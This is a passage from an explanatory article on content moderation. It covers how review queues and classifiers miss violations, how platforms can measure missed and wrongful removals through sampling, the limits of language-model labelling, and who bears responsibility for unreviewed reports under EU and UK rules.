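After a month, the platform retrains the classifier on 300,000 new verdicts, none of which concerns the slur. The new version still scores posts that use the slur at about 0.02. It may score them lower if reviewers cleared some ordinary posts about the fruit. Another year of reviews would not help, because the extra verdicts would cover the same kinds of posts.

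Moderators also review many posts that are obviously offensive. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* examined the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores in each language or country it covered. On average, 38% of these tweets contained profane or aggressive language but did not target a protected group. A classifier trained on verdicts about such posts can learn that swearing is not necessarily hateful, but it learns little about how to recognize hate speech that contains no swearing.

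A similar loop can preserve wrongful removals. If software removes a harmless type of post and the people who posted it don't appeal, no reviewer corrects the mistake. If the platform trains the software on automatic removals as if they were confirmed violations, the software will become more likely to repeat it.

Outside information can reveal missed content. Meta's engineers wrote a classifier by hand for the racist emojis that followed the 2021 European football final, but that abuse was unusually conspicuous. User reports can also help if they reach a reviewer, but a low score can prevent that, as it did with the Polish post about transgender people.

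### Meta's optimistic scores

A platform can also review some posts in order to learn from them. According to Avadhanula and colleagues, Meta's previous ranking model did too little of this to respond quickly to new kinds of violation. Their 2022 system rates classifiers optimistically when reviewers have judged few of the posts those classifiers flagged.

The system does this by raising the multiplier it applies to the classifier's score. Suppose a new classifier gives a post a score of 0.8. The best estimate of the classifier's multiplier is 2, but with so few reviews the true value could plausibly be as high as 7. The system uses 7, so the post's predicted severity is 5.6 instead of 1.6, and the post moves up the queue.

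The estimate rises if reviewers then find serious violations among the classifier's posts and falls if they find mostly harmless ones. Either way, the uncertainty shrinks, and the bonus roughly halves each time the number of comparable reviews quadruples. Older reviews gradually count for less, so the bonus should grow again for a classifier whose posts reviewers have stopped seeing.

This method helps Meta find out quickly whether a new classifier works well, but it ranks only posts that some classifier has already flagged. On the invented platform, it could help with the 1,000 flagged violations that reviewers don't reach, but not with the 2,200 that the software never flagged. Someone would have to suspect the fruit slur and build a classifier for it before this method could help catch it.

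It is also unclear how much the optimism bonus contributes, because the 13% gain in Meta's field test was for the whole system, including its new way of combining classifiers. Meta set the size of the bonus with a simulator that used the past 30 days of data, which presumably had verdicts only for posts that the old system had chosen for review.

### When optimism is not enough

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, prove that optimism alone can leave an entire category of posts unreviewed. In their mathematical model, a post's type is the set of features software can detect, such as its format or certain words. The software can't detect how harmful the individual post is, which varies within each type.

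The software provisionally keeps or removes each new post, decides whether it enters the review queue, and sets the order of review. A review reveals exactly how harmful the post is and corrects any mistake. Until then, a wrong decision does the same amount of damage in every period for as long as people would view the post.

In the example where optimism fails, 50% of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful. Text posts attract views for 96 times as long as videos. The software has information about how harmful text posts tend to be, but none about videos.

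Reviewing a text post is valuable because the software can otherwise only guess about it, and the post will be around for a long time. A video soon stops getting views, so reviewing one prevents little harm even on the most optimistic assumption. The rule lets roughly 48 times as many text posts as videos wait in the queue, and reviewers take posts from whichever type has more waiting, so they almost certainly never review a video. With no verdicts on videos to learn from, the software leaves every video up.

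A few reviews would have been enough to fix this. They would have shown that most videos were harmful, and the software could then have removed all videos automatically and been right 95% of the time. The optimistic rule misses this opportunity because it counts only a review's effect on the post being reviewed, not how the verdict would improve the software's predictions about later posts.

Lykouris and Weng therefore add a second queue, which holds one post at a time. When that queue is empty, the software fills it with the next post whose type it can't yet judge to be harmful or harmless on average. Reviewers take that post before any other. Once the software has enough verdicts on a type, it stops sending posts of that type to the second queue.

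In a simulation of a similar case, about 38,000 posts of the unfamiliar type arrived. The optimistic rule sent none of them for review. With the second queue, the software detected early on that most of them were harmful.

Admission to the main queue depends on how busy reviewers are. The software admits a post if

β × expected harm per period without a review × lifetime ≥ number of posts of the same type waiting

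The platform sets β, and a higher value admits more posts to review. Suppose β is 0.01, the expected harm from leaving the software's decision unchecked is 0.5 per period, and the post will attract views for 1,000 periods. The left side is then 5, so the software admits the post if no more than five similar posts are waiting. When reviewers fall behind, the software admits only posts where a mistake would do a lot of harm. When they are less busy, it admits others too. A fixed threshold would admit the same posts in both situations.

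The main result compares this method with an ideal planner who has the same number of reviewers but already knows how harmful each type of post tends to be and loses nothing while posts wait. Once the software has had time to learn, its losses beyond the planner's grow at most roughly with the square root of how long posts attract views. If posts attract views for 100 times as long, these extra losses grow at most about tenfold, but they can grow a hundredfold if the software sends all posts or none to reviewers. Another version of the method learns from features that types share, so it doesn't need separate verdicts for each type.

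Lykouris and Weng argue against reserving a fixed share of reviewers' time for labelling, because a fixed share can't adapt to surges in posts and can waste reviewing time. A platform may still want such a reserve for measurement. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling*, for example, uses labels from an unbiased sample only to measure violations and keeps the labelling separate from the models that enforce the rules.

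The proof assumes that reviewers are always right, but a reviewer who doesn't recognise the fruit slur will mark the post as harmless, and the software will then leave similar posts up with more confidence. The model also assumes that each type's average harm stays the same, but people can change the coded language they use.

The method also relies on the software distinguishing the relevant types of post. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 posts that mention the fruit are abusive, and the software can't distinguish them from recipes. Reviewers will correctly find that posts about the fruit are harmless on average, and these posts will stop going to the second queue. Reviewers may still catch a few of the abusive ones through the main queue, but the software will leave the rest up.

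### Evidence from real platforms

Lykouris and Weng tested their method only on simulated posts. Research on working platforms provides more evidence about the size of the problem than about whether their method works.

*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) gives a real example of the gap between apparent and true recall. Bluesky is a social network whose moderation service attaches warning labels to harmful posts. People recruited to judge a random sample of posts found 27 harmful ones. Bluesky had labelled only 6 of them, a recall of 22%, although every post it had labelled in the sample was harmful.

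Automated systems applied all six labels, catching 6 of the 10 harmful posts of the kinds they handle. The other 17 were of kinds that depend on human moderators, and Bluesky had labelled none of them. According to the study, these moderators usually see only posts that users report or that otherwise come to their attention. Because there were only 27 harmful posts, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 42%. People also disagreed a lot about what counts as rude or intolerant, so a stricter or more lenient group would have found a different number.

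One way to limit the harm done while looking for missed cases is to search only just below the current threshold. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proposes this for decisions where mistakes do more damage further from the threshold. This suits a bank, which could lose a lot of money by lending to very unpromising applicants. For a platform, reviewing an unpromising post takes only the reviewer's time. A platform that searched only near the threshold would also miss the fruit slur, which scores 0.02, far below the 0.30 at which reviewers stop.

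When a platform finds missed cases, it needs to know why its software missed them. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a working system for screening content quality that takes misses found by a separate audit and sorts them by cause. The software may have misinterpreted the content, given it a badly calibrated score, or applied an unclear policy. Lowering the threshold might fix misses caused by badly calibrated scores, but it would be a poor remedy for a slur that the model misinterprets. The paper presents the sorting as a tool for later repairs, and it does not change live decisions.

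Language models could make these searches much cheaper, because they can judge far more posts than people can. But a model that fails to recognize the fruit slur when it selects posts will probably miss it again when it reviews them. *PinSieve* also uses model-written explanations as training material, and spot checks found that 7.8% of them were not faithful. A platform would learn more by giving some of the low-scoring posts to a different model, or to people who know the slang.

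## How to measure what was filtered out

To find out how many violations its software misses, a platform needs people to judge posts that the software did not select. People can't judge every such post, so the platform has them judge a random sample and estimates the total from the result. Violations are rare among these posts, so even a large sample contains only a few.

### Sampling the unreviewed pool

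The platform first decides which posts the estimate covers. The invented platform could use all 986,000 posts from one day that were still up two days later and that no person had reviewed. The list should include flagged posts that reviewers never reached and posts with reports that software closed. Staff should also save a copy of each sampled post, because authors may edit or delete it.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) point out in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that this EU law requires platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is, but doesn't specify which posts to test it on. A platform could test it on everything visible or only on posts that users reported, and these choices lead to different accuracy figures.

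Software then draws 3,000 posts at random, giving each the same chance whatever its score or audience. Reviewers judge them without seeing scores or earlier reports, since a reviewer who sees a score of 0.02 may assume the post is harmless. They still need to see the rest of the conversation. Fewer than one in 300 of these posts breaks the rules, and people's standards can shift when violations are that rare, so it helps to mix the sample into reviewers' ordinary work.

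The most important reviewer error is marking harmless posts as violations. If reviewers do this to one harmless post in 1,000, the sample will include about three false violations and roughly ten real ones. Specialists should therefore recheck every apparent violation, which is only about a dozen posts.

Suppose the sample contains 10 violations. The estimate for the whole pool is 10 ÷ 3,000 × 986,000, or about 3,300, close to the true number of 3,200. The platform took down 6,800 violations, so its estimated recall is 6,800 ÷ (6,800 + 3,300), or 67%.

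Chance could easily have produced 6 violations or 15. A 95% confidence interval accounts for this variation. If the platform repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true number. Here the interval runs from roughly 1,600 to 6,000 missed violations, which corresponds to a recall of about 53% to 81%. The table shows how larger samples narrow the range.

| Posts sampled | Violations expected | Missed violations (95% interval) | Recall | Share of one day's review capacity |
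|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3,000 | 10 | 1,600–6,000 | 53–81% | 30% |
| 12,000 | 39 | 2,300–4,400 | 61–75% | 120% |
| 30,000 | 97 | 2,600–3,900 | 64–72% | 300% |

Halving the range takes about four times as many reviews. Rarer violations also take more reviews to measure. Wei and colleagues calculate that estimating a violation rate to within a fifth of its value takes 9,508 labels when the rate is 1% and 95,941 when it is 0.1%.

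A platform can spread the 3,000 reviews over a month, at 100 a day. That uses 1% of its reviewing time and leaves up about 15 violations a day that reviewers would otherwise have reached. The range for the month's recall is as wide as the range for a single day's recall would be if all 3,000 reviews were done that day, because the width depends on the number of violations in the sample and hardly at all on the size of the pool.

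Such a small sample is slow to reveal a change. If the number of missed violations rose by half, the monthly sample would contain about 15 of them instead of 10, but two months would differ by that much by chance alone about three times in ten.

### Sampling automatic removals

The same steps work for posts that software removed. Reviewers judge 400 of the day's 4,000 automatic removals, mixed with other posts so that they can't tell which ones software took down. They should find about 20 that broke no rule. The 95% interval then runs from roughly 120 to 300 wrongful removals a day, and the check uses 4% of one day's capacity.

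The platform also needs this result to calculate recall, because the figure of 6,800 depends on 3,800 of the automatic removals being correct. The extra uncertainty barely changes the range, because a hundred removals more or less is small compared with thousands of missed violations.

Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company samples the posts it has acted on and has people label them again. But the company combines removals by software and by reviewers in one figure. On the invented platform, precision would be 97% for all removals combined, but 95% for those by software alone.

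The Oversight Board urged Meta to continuously check a representative sample of automatic removals and reverse any mistakes. Meta says it does this, but the Board says Meta has not published information to demonstrate it.

### Sampling by score band

A platform can find more violations with the same number of reviews by sampling high-scoring posts more heavily. It divides the pool into bands by classifier score, takes a random sample from each, and multiplies each band's share of violations by the number of posts in that band. On the invented platform, 3,000 reviews might produce this result:

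| Band | Posts | Posts sampled | Violations found | Posts represented by each sampled post | Estimated violations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged but not reached | 10,000 | 200 | 20 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Just below the flagging threshold | 30,000 | 300 | 6 | 100 | 600 |
| All lower scores | 946,000 | 2,500 | 4 | 378 | 1,500 |
| **Total** | **986,000** | **3,000** | **30** | | **3,100** |

Without the reweighting, 30 violations in 3,000 posts would give an estimate of about 9,900 in the pool, three times the true number. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the reweighted estimate, because people still decide what counts as a violation.

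The sample contains three times as many violations as a random one, but its typical error is only about 18% smaller. A random sample would need about 4,400 posts to match that accuracy. The gain in accuracy is modest because half of the missed violations have low scores, and the sample still contains only four of those.

Results on real comments are similar. Wei and colleagues simulated the method on 1.7 million comments from news sites, and the best version needed as few as half as many labels as random sampling. In six Reddit communities, it saved 15% to 42% of the labels. They recommend dividing posts into bands of equal size and reviewing a small pilot sample from each to decide where further reviews would help most.

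Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a version that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. A post's chance of selection is proportional to

views × (risk score + small constant)

The constant gives posts with very low scores some chance of selection. The system divides each sampled post's contribution by its chance of selection, so a post that was ten times as likely to enter the sample counts a tenth as much. This sampling method raised the share of violations in the sample 6- to 11-fold compared with sampling by views alone.

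Sampling can favor high-scoring content too heavily. If the invented platform put 2,900 of its reviews into the top two bands and only 100 into the lowest, reviewers would find about 180 violations, but the estimate's typical error would be nearly four times that of a random sample. Most such samples would contain no low-scoring violations, so the most common estimate would be about 1,600, half the true number. In Pinterest's simulations, moderate use of risk scores narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, while extreme use made it almost three times as wide as moderate use did.

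### Rare and severe harms

If the unreviewed pool contains five credible death threats each day, a random sample of 3,000 posts would include one of them about once in every 66 samples. With one sample a month, that is about once every five and a half years.

A random sample can contain no violations even when the pool it came from has many. As a rule of thumb, if a random sample of *n* items contains none, the true rate is below 3 ÷ *n* with 95% confidence. For a sample of 3,000 posts the limit is 0.1%, so a pool of about a million posts could still contain nearly 1,000 threats. Meta's *Prevalence* (2025) explains that the company can also give only an upper limit for violations that people seldom see, for example that no more than 4 in 10,000 views were of terrorist propaganda.

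For these harms, a platform has to search where they are most likely: near known offenders, in reports from the police and specialist charities, and among posts similar to earlier cases. Staff can then work out why the software missed each case. The number they find is a minimum and a poor measure of the rate, because it depends on how hard they looked.

OECD's *Meta Platforms Ran AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Ads Across Its Networks* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary, reports that researchers found over 50 paid advertisements with AI-generated child sexual abuse images that Meta had run between November 2025 and August 2026. This is strong evidence of a failure, but it can't show what share of such advertisements Meta's software blocked.

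### The elusion test in legal cases

Lawyers have used a similar check, called an elusion test, for years. In American lawsuits, each side may have to search millions of its own documents and hand over the relevant ones, often using software to narrow them down. The law firm Sidley describes the test as a review of a random sample from the "null set", which contains the documents that matched no search term and those that reviewers rejected. The elusion rate is the share of the sample that is relevant.

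A low elusion rate can be misleading. In a case about Biomet's hip implants, the company used keywords to cut 19.5 million documents to 3.9 million. A random sample suggested, with 99% confidence, that between 0.55% and 1.33% of the documents Biomet had excluded were relevant, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana's *Order Regarding Discovery of ESI*. The opposing side wanted Biomet to search all 19.5 million again with better software. In April 2013, the judge refused to order this because the sample suggested that the new search would find a "comparatively modest" number of documents, and it would cost a million dollars or more.

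National Law Review's *Court Permits Combination of Predictive Coding and Keyword Search* (2013) converts the percentages into document counts. The keyword search found about 180,000 to 230,000 relevant documents and missed about 86,000 to 210,000. The extremes of these ranges put its recall between 46% and 73%. The judge may still have been right about the cost, but the low percentage made it hard to see how many relevant documents were missing.

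The invented platform's elusion rate, the share of unreviewed posts that are violations, is even lower at 0.32%, although the platform misses almost a third of all violations. Reporting only the elusion rate therefore makes a platform's moderation look far better than reporting recall does.

Lawyers often use a sample of about 2,400 documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) traces this number to a margin of error of 2 percentage points with 95% confidence, and describes an "odd fixation" on the number. On the invented platform, 2% of the unreviewed pool would be almost 20,000 posts, twice the number of violations on the whole platform. The actual margin is narrower when violations are rare, but the standard 2-point figure doesn't show how uncertain recall is. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) says vendors and commentators have "grossly exaggerated" how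 accurately such samples measure recall.

An elusion sample can also overestimate recall if it leaves out documents that reviewers wrongly rejected. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* recommends sampling the reviewed documents too, both accepted and rejected. On the invented platform, reviewers cleared 7,000 posts. If they had been wrong about 5% of these, another 350 violations would have stayed up, and a sample of the unreviewed pool would have missed them all.

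### Prevalence, and what it leaves out

Several large platforms already take random samples of views rather than posts. Meta samples views, has people label the content viewed, and calculates the share of views that went to violating content. It samples more heavily where violations are more likely, such as in groups, and gives a 95% range for the result. Two people may label the same item, with a third settling disagreements.

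A view counts toward prevalence even if the platform removes the post an hour later. Prevalence therefore includes views that happened because review was slow, which a sample of posts that are still up would miss.

But prevalence alone doesn't measure recall. It can fall because the platform catches more violations, because users post fewer of them, or because people view more harmless content. A global figure also hides concentrated harm. If violations make up 2% of views in a language that accounts for 1% of all views, they add only 0.02 percentage points to the global figure. Meta's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) includes a suggestion from outside experts to publish prevalence for particular areas of the world. Pinterest's system can break down one daily sample by country, though the estimates for small countries are less certain.

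Meta's figures also exclude private messages. In a company survey, 19% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said they had seen unwanted nudity or sexual images. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said in a deposition that people sent most of the explicit images in private messages (Rozen, 2026, *Meta survey found 19% of young teen Instagram users saw unwanted nude or sexual images*).

The survey is consistent with a prevalence of about 0.1%, because someone who views 200 posts a day at that rate sees a violation every five days on average. Surveys count people instead of views and can cover messages that the company does not sample. But they depend on memory, and the unwanted images people report may not break a rule.

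### Appeals, test posts and outside audits

Appeals produce much higher error rates than random samples. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that rules on disputes between users and platforms in the EU, reviewed nearly 600 removals in the year to March 2026 and disagreed with the platform in 52% of them. The centre's *Transparency Report* (2026) puts the figure for Facebook at 55%, whereas Meta estimates from its own sample that about 9% of its removals there are wrong.

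The two figures come from different judges, but selection probably explains most of the gap, because people are more likely to appeal if they think they will win. When users complained about posts that platforms had left up, the Centre disagreed with the platform in 63% of the cases it reviewed, but that doesn't mean 63% of the posts people report break the rules.

Platforms can also influence the reversal rate. In 72% of the Centre's decisions, the platform did not supply the content, so the user won by default. The overall reversal rate is 59% without these default cases and 88% with them. Most of the default cases were about suspended accounts, so the cases the Centre could examine are not typical of those it received.

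Users have appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems under the EU's rules, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission. These appeals are most useful for finding mistakes to investigate.

User reports have a similar bias. At Pinterest, prevalence correlated only weakly with the number of reports that reviewers confirmed. Dobi and colleagues note that some people do not report harmful content because they were looking for it.

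A platform can also send known violations through its software as test posts and count how many it catches. If the software flags 170 of 200, it catches 85% of them, with a 95% interval of about 79% to 89%. The result applies only to the mix of violations the testers chose. If they have never heard of the fruit slur from the previous section, they won't include it, and the software's score will be too high. Test posts are more useful for rare and severe harms, where random samples fail, as long as staff run them in a closed copy of the system where users can't see them.

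Outside researchers can choose their own sample and have no stake in the result. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) studied 97 popular Reddit communities, where volunteers do much of the moderation. They used classifiers to find comments that might break any of eight widely shared norms, and paid people to check a sample. Moderators had removed about 5% of violating comments in 2016–17 and 10.5% in December 2020.

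These figures are lower than the 22% recall that researchers measured at Bluesky, but the studies used different definitions. Park and colleagues applied the same eight norms to every community, although some allow vulgar comments. Their classifiers were also trained on comments that moderators had removed, so the classifiers may have missed the same kinds of violation as the moderators.

Recall varies widely even within Reddit. Wei and colleagues estimated recall for personal attacks in six communities in December 2022, and found about 10% in a politics community and 84% in a legal advice community. Both figures are upper limits because the researchers, working from incomplete public records of removed comments, had to assume that every removal was a personal attack. But moderators of the legal advice community also remove many off-topic comments. A platform has the missing records and could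 do the same study much more accurately.

### When the measurement changes

A change in labelling can raise or lower a prevalence figure. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta's figure for adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and workflows, which affected how people labelled the samples.

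Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) says that better training raised the measured prevalence of violent content on Facebook. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram to improved measurement and says that actual views of it had not increased.

If the new labels are more accurate, the earlier figures were too low. The confidence intervals did not reflect this because they cover only random sampling error. Meta's intervals for Instagram before and after the change do not overlap.

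A platform can separate the two effects by relabelling an old sample with the new method. If the previous quarter's sample also gives about 0.10% under the new training, the change in labelling explains the whole increase. If it still gives 0.065%, people did see more nudity. Meta's summary includes no such comparison. Pinterest sometimes relabels old samples when its rules or instructions change, to keep its figures comparable.

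In March 2026, Meta also announced that it was using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. The next one, the *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), covers the first half of the year. Nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and Meta credits the drop to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. Violent content rose by about 0.05 percentage points on both Facebook and Instagram, and Meta attributes the rise to real-world events.

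The report's overview does not say whether AI labelled the samples behind these figures. If Meta changed both its enforcement and its labelling in the same period, either change could have caused the measured fall in nudity. Having people label part of each sample would show how much of the fall was real.

### AI that filters, reviews and measures

AI makes measurement far cheaper. At Pinterest, a language model labels the daily samples for less than a tenth of the cost of human review, and its overall accuracy is within about 3% of human reviewers' accuracy. A platform that once measured prevalence every month or quarter can measure it daily and notice new problems much sooner.

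But rare violations make small error rates matter a great deal. The measured share of violations is

recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the model wrongly marks as violations. If 0.1% of posts break the rules and the model marks 0.1% of the harmless ones, about half of the posts it marks are harmless.

Some models do much worse than that. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Anthropic's small model Haiku labelled 1.25 million comments from news sites and marked 22.3% of them as toxic. It marked 65% of the comments that human raters considered toxic, but also 18.8% of those they did not. Solving the formula for the true share gives about 7.6%, a third of Haiku's figure. Haiku had no detailed rules for what counts as toxic, and a model that has been given such rules and tested should do better.

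Correcting the figure works only if the platform knows the error rates precisely. Suppose a model checks all 986,000 unreviewed posts on the invented platform and flags 90% of the violations and 1% of the harmless posts. It flags about 12,700 posts, of which only 2,900 are violations. If the platform knows only that the false-positive rate is between 0.8% and 1.2%, the corrected estimate could be anywhere from 1,000 to 5,400 violations, which is no more precise than an estimate from having people judge 3,000 posts.

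People's time is better spent checking the posts the model marked. After judging 500 of the 12,700, they could estimate that between about 2,400 and 3,300 are real violations. This accounts for the false alarms but not for the violations the model called harmless.

Missed violations are hardest to measure when the same kind of model does both the filtering and the measuring. Suppose the measuring model detects only 20% of the 3,200 violations that the platform missed, because it learned from the same verdicts as the filter. It would find 640, and the platform would report a recall of 91% instead of the true 68%. If a model with different weaknesses detected 80% of them, the platform would report 73%.

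Testing the model on posts the platform has already removed would not show how many violations the model misses, because those posts are the violations the platform's software can recognise. Dobi and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the posts for human checking from the same random sample as the measurement, but this requires a lot of checking. Even if people looked at 300 posts the model had called harmless and found no mistakes, there could still be almost 10,000 missed violations in the pool.

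The risk grows when language models also replace reviewers, as they have for about half of Meta's review requests. If the filter, the reviewer and the measuring model all misread the fruit slur, their verdicts agree, and there is no sign of a problem in the records. Facebook's older statistical system CLARA, which Makhijani and colleagues mention, used reviewers' decisions to estimate both prevalence and the reviewers' error rates. Comparing verdicts like this can expose a reviewer who often differs from the others, but not a mistake that all of them make.

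If the platform uses another developer's model to measure what was filtered out, people can concentrate on the posts where the two models disagree. They would still need to judge a random sample of posts to find violations that both models miss.

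## Who answers for a decision that no person made

In September 2025, an Instagram user posted an eight-second video of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. Meta's software flagged it the next day as potentially harmful and likely to spread. A few days later, two users reported it for pornography, and one of them appealed when it stayed up. Each time, the video got too low a priority to reach a human reviewer, according to the Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*. The user who appealed told the Board that the video was AI-generated and impersonated a friend without her consent. In June 2026, the Board ruled that Meta had to remove it.

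Meta had left the video up for months, but no one at the company had decided to do so before the Board took the case.

### One report and the people behind it

In a hypothetical case, a user reports a post as a threat. The platform's policy team has given this type of threat a severity of 10, and the classifier estimates a 40% chance of a violation, so the predicted severity is 4. The post will probably get another 400 views. The ranking formula adds a constant of 1,000 to those views and multiplies the total by the predicted severity, so the post's value is (400 + 1,000) × 4, or 5,600.

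Reviewers who read the language can check 200 posts a day. On both days the report is open, they get down to posts with a value of about 6,000. When they stop on the second day, 12 posts are still ahead of this one. Software closes the report after 48 hours because the platform keeps unread reports open longer only if the chance of a violation is at least 50%.

| Who | What they decided | What they can truthfully say | What would have led to a review |
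|---|---|---|---|
| Policy team | The severity of each type of violation | They weighed types of harm and never saw this post | A severity of 11 |
| Engineers | How the classifier works and when reports close | They tested the settings on thousands of posts, not on this one | An estimate of 45% |
| Managers | How many reviews to pay for | They set a budget months earlier | 13 more reviews on the second day |
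| Contractor | Who works which shift | It supplied every review in its contract | Nothing within its contract |
| Reviewer | Verdicts on the posts in the queue | The report never appeared on the screen | Nothing |

All five statements are true, but they are not equally good excuses. People who set a rule decide in advance what will happen to everyone it affects, even if they never see a case. The policy team, the engineers and the managers all made such choices, while the contractor and the reviewer did not.

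A higher severity or a better estimate would have moved this post ahead of another, whose report might have closed unread instead. Only more reviewing time or fewer posts in the queue would have avoided leaving a report unread. The managers' decision therefore has the most effect on how many reports go unread, while the other settings mainly affect which ones.

Whoever approved the closing rule has the most to explain. Without the rule, the report would have been late but still open. The rule may be sensible if someone regularly checks a sample of closed reports and finds few violations. Without those checks, nobody knows how many reports of real violations it closes. A platform could give each setting a named owner who receives its error rate and has to reapprove the setting every few months.

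Even a technological glitch usually starts with a change that somebody made, tested and released, though it is easy to blame the technology instead. Combs (2026), in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*, reports that Meta blamed technological glitches for removing posts about American protests and a Brazilian election, after the Board criticised the removals.

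### The records that would settle it

To find out why a report went unread, an investigator would need:

- the version of the classifier and the score it gave
- the severity weights and thresholds in force at the time, and who approved them
- the post's place in the queue over time, and how far down reviewers got
- the reason the user gave, and any older report that software merged with this one
- the reason for closing, and whether anyone had opened the report.

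Engineers can use these records to replay the two days with one setting changed and see whether reviewers would have reached the post, as in the last column of the table. The model version is easy to forget, but without it engineers may rescore the post with a newer classifier, get 70%, and wrongly conclude that the queue broke down.

At one kilobyte per record, records of the invented platform's 20,000 daily flagged posts would take up only 20 megabytes a day. Privacy is a harder problem than storage, since the records would show who reported whom and might preserve details of deleted posts. The platform would have to restrict access to the records and delete them after a set time.

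Meta evidently keeps some of this information, because it could tell the Board that the Polish post about transgender people had low severity and virality scores. The ruling on the AI-generated video reports only that Meta did not prioritise it. The reason could be a low score, a small predicted audience or too few reviewers, and each would need a different fix.

### What EU law gives the person affected

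Legal responsibility is easier to assign. The EU's Digital Services Act (Council of the EU, 2022) places its duties on the company that provides the service. The company can't avoid them by blaming a contractor or a model.

Article 16 lets anyone send a company a notice explaining why they think a particular post is illegal and where to find it. The company must decide on the notice in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner" and tell the sender what it decided and how to challenge it. The company may use software to make the decision, but it must tell the sender if it does.

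Auto-closing is hard to reconcile with this. If the company closes a notice without deciding anything, it has not done what the article requires. The company could argue that closing the notice is a decision to leave the post up because the classifier gave the post a low score. But if that score doesn't reflect the sender's explanation, the notice had no effect on the outcome, which hardly seems diligent.

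A low place in the queue is easier to defend because the article sets no deadline in hours. Dealing with the most dangerous posts first is a reasonable way to be diligent, as long as the other notices eventually get a decision.

If a notice allows a diligent company to recognise that a post is illegal without detailed legal analysis, the law treats the company as knowing about the post, which can make it liable if it ignores the notice. The wording does not require an employee to have read the notice, so closing it unread would probably not be a defence.

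Article 16 does not cover complaints that a post breaks only the platform's own rules. Two people who object to the same post may therefore have different rights, depending on whether they sent a legal notice or used an ordinary reporting menu.

Article 17 requires the company to give people reasons when it removes or demotes their posts, stops their payments or suspends their accounts. The company must name the law or rule it applied, describe the facts, and say whether software found the post or helped make the decision. The article does not mention scores, thresholds or model versions.

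Someone who reports a post gets no such statement if the post stays up, because the company has restricted nothing. Placing a post low in the review queue is not a restriction either, although showing it lower in people's feeds can be.

Article 20 partly makes up for this. It gives people at least six months to complain, free of charge, whether the company removed their post or rejected their notice. The company must send them a "reasoned decision". Qualified staff must supervise these decisions, and the company may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". Small companies are exempt from Article 20, but not from Articles 16 and 17.

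Auto-closing looks weakest on this point. If software closes a complaint because 48 hours have passed, either there was no reasoned decision or the software made it alone. A company might argue that its staff supervise the whole system and check samples. That could satisfy the requirement for supervision, but the ban on purely automated decisions is a separate condition. A low place in the queue could also break the rules if complaints in one language always wait much longer than others, because the company must handle complaints in a timely and non-discriminatory way.

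The clearest examples of auto-closing in the Board's rulings fall outside these rules. The deepfake of the Indian public figure and the video at the start of this section concerned users outside the EU. The Polish case was in the EU, but users reported the post in spring 2023, a few months before the duties applied to Facebook. If software closed two hate speech complaints as duplicates today, as it did then, Meta could not rely on an earlier low score and would have to show that a person had considered the objection they raised.

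People who are still dissatisfied can go to court or to a certified dispute body. The dispute body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. The platform pays the fees if the user wins, but it does not have to accept the decision. If the user wins by default, as in most of Appeals Centre Europe's decisions, the result does not show why the platform made the original decision.

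A platform should probably also keep its records for more than a year, because a user has six months to complain, the company needs some time to reply, and a dispute body can take up to 180 days.

### Ofcom's priorities and the 48-hour deadlines

In Britain, Ofcom's draft *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) would have certain services consider audience, harm and likely illegality when deciding the order in which to review content. The draft was not in force when Ofcom published it in June.

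The hypothetical threat has a small audience and only a 40% chance of being a violation, so a platform could follow this measure carefully and still never review it. The three factors help rank posts, but they don't guarantee that reviewers will reach any particular one. They do make it harder for a company to claim that nobody chose the order, because the company has to decide how much each factor counts.

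Deadlines are more useful to someone whose report is waiting. The Oversight Board's ruling on the AI-generated video lists several for removing sexual images shared without consent. Platforms have 48 hours from notification in the United States, 48 hours in Britain, and 24 hours from a complaint in India.

If a report under Meta's 48-hour closing rule counted as a legal notification, the American deadline would expire when the rule closed the report. An ordinary report from a stranger may not count, so a platform needs a separate form for legal notifications or some other way to identify them before the closing rule applies.

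### Threats nobody read and accounts nobody could recover

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), published on 4 June, is its first ruling on a permanent ban. Meta referred the case to the Board, and explains in its own *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) that it found the case difficult because it created tension between safety, voice and dignity.

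The Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers, and two of its posts showed a bullseye over the face of the journalist mentioned earlier. Meta reviewed neither post promptly, and she had to complain through people she knew at the company. After her first complaint, Meta removed a different post that insulted her. It found the threats only after her second complaint. Meta disabled the account, and the Board agreed with that decision.

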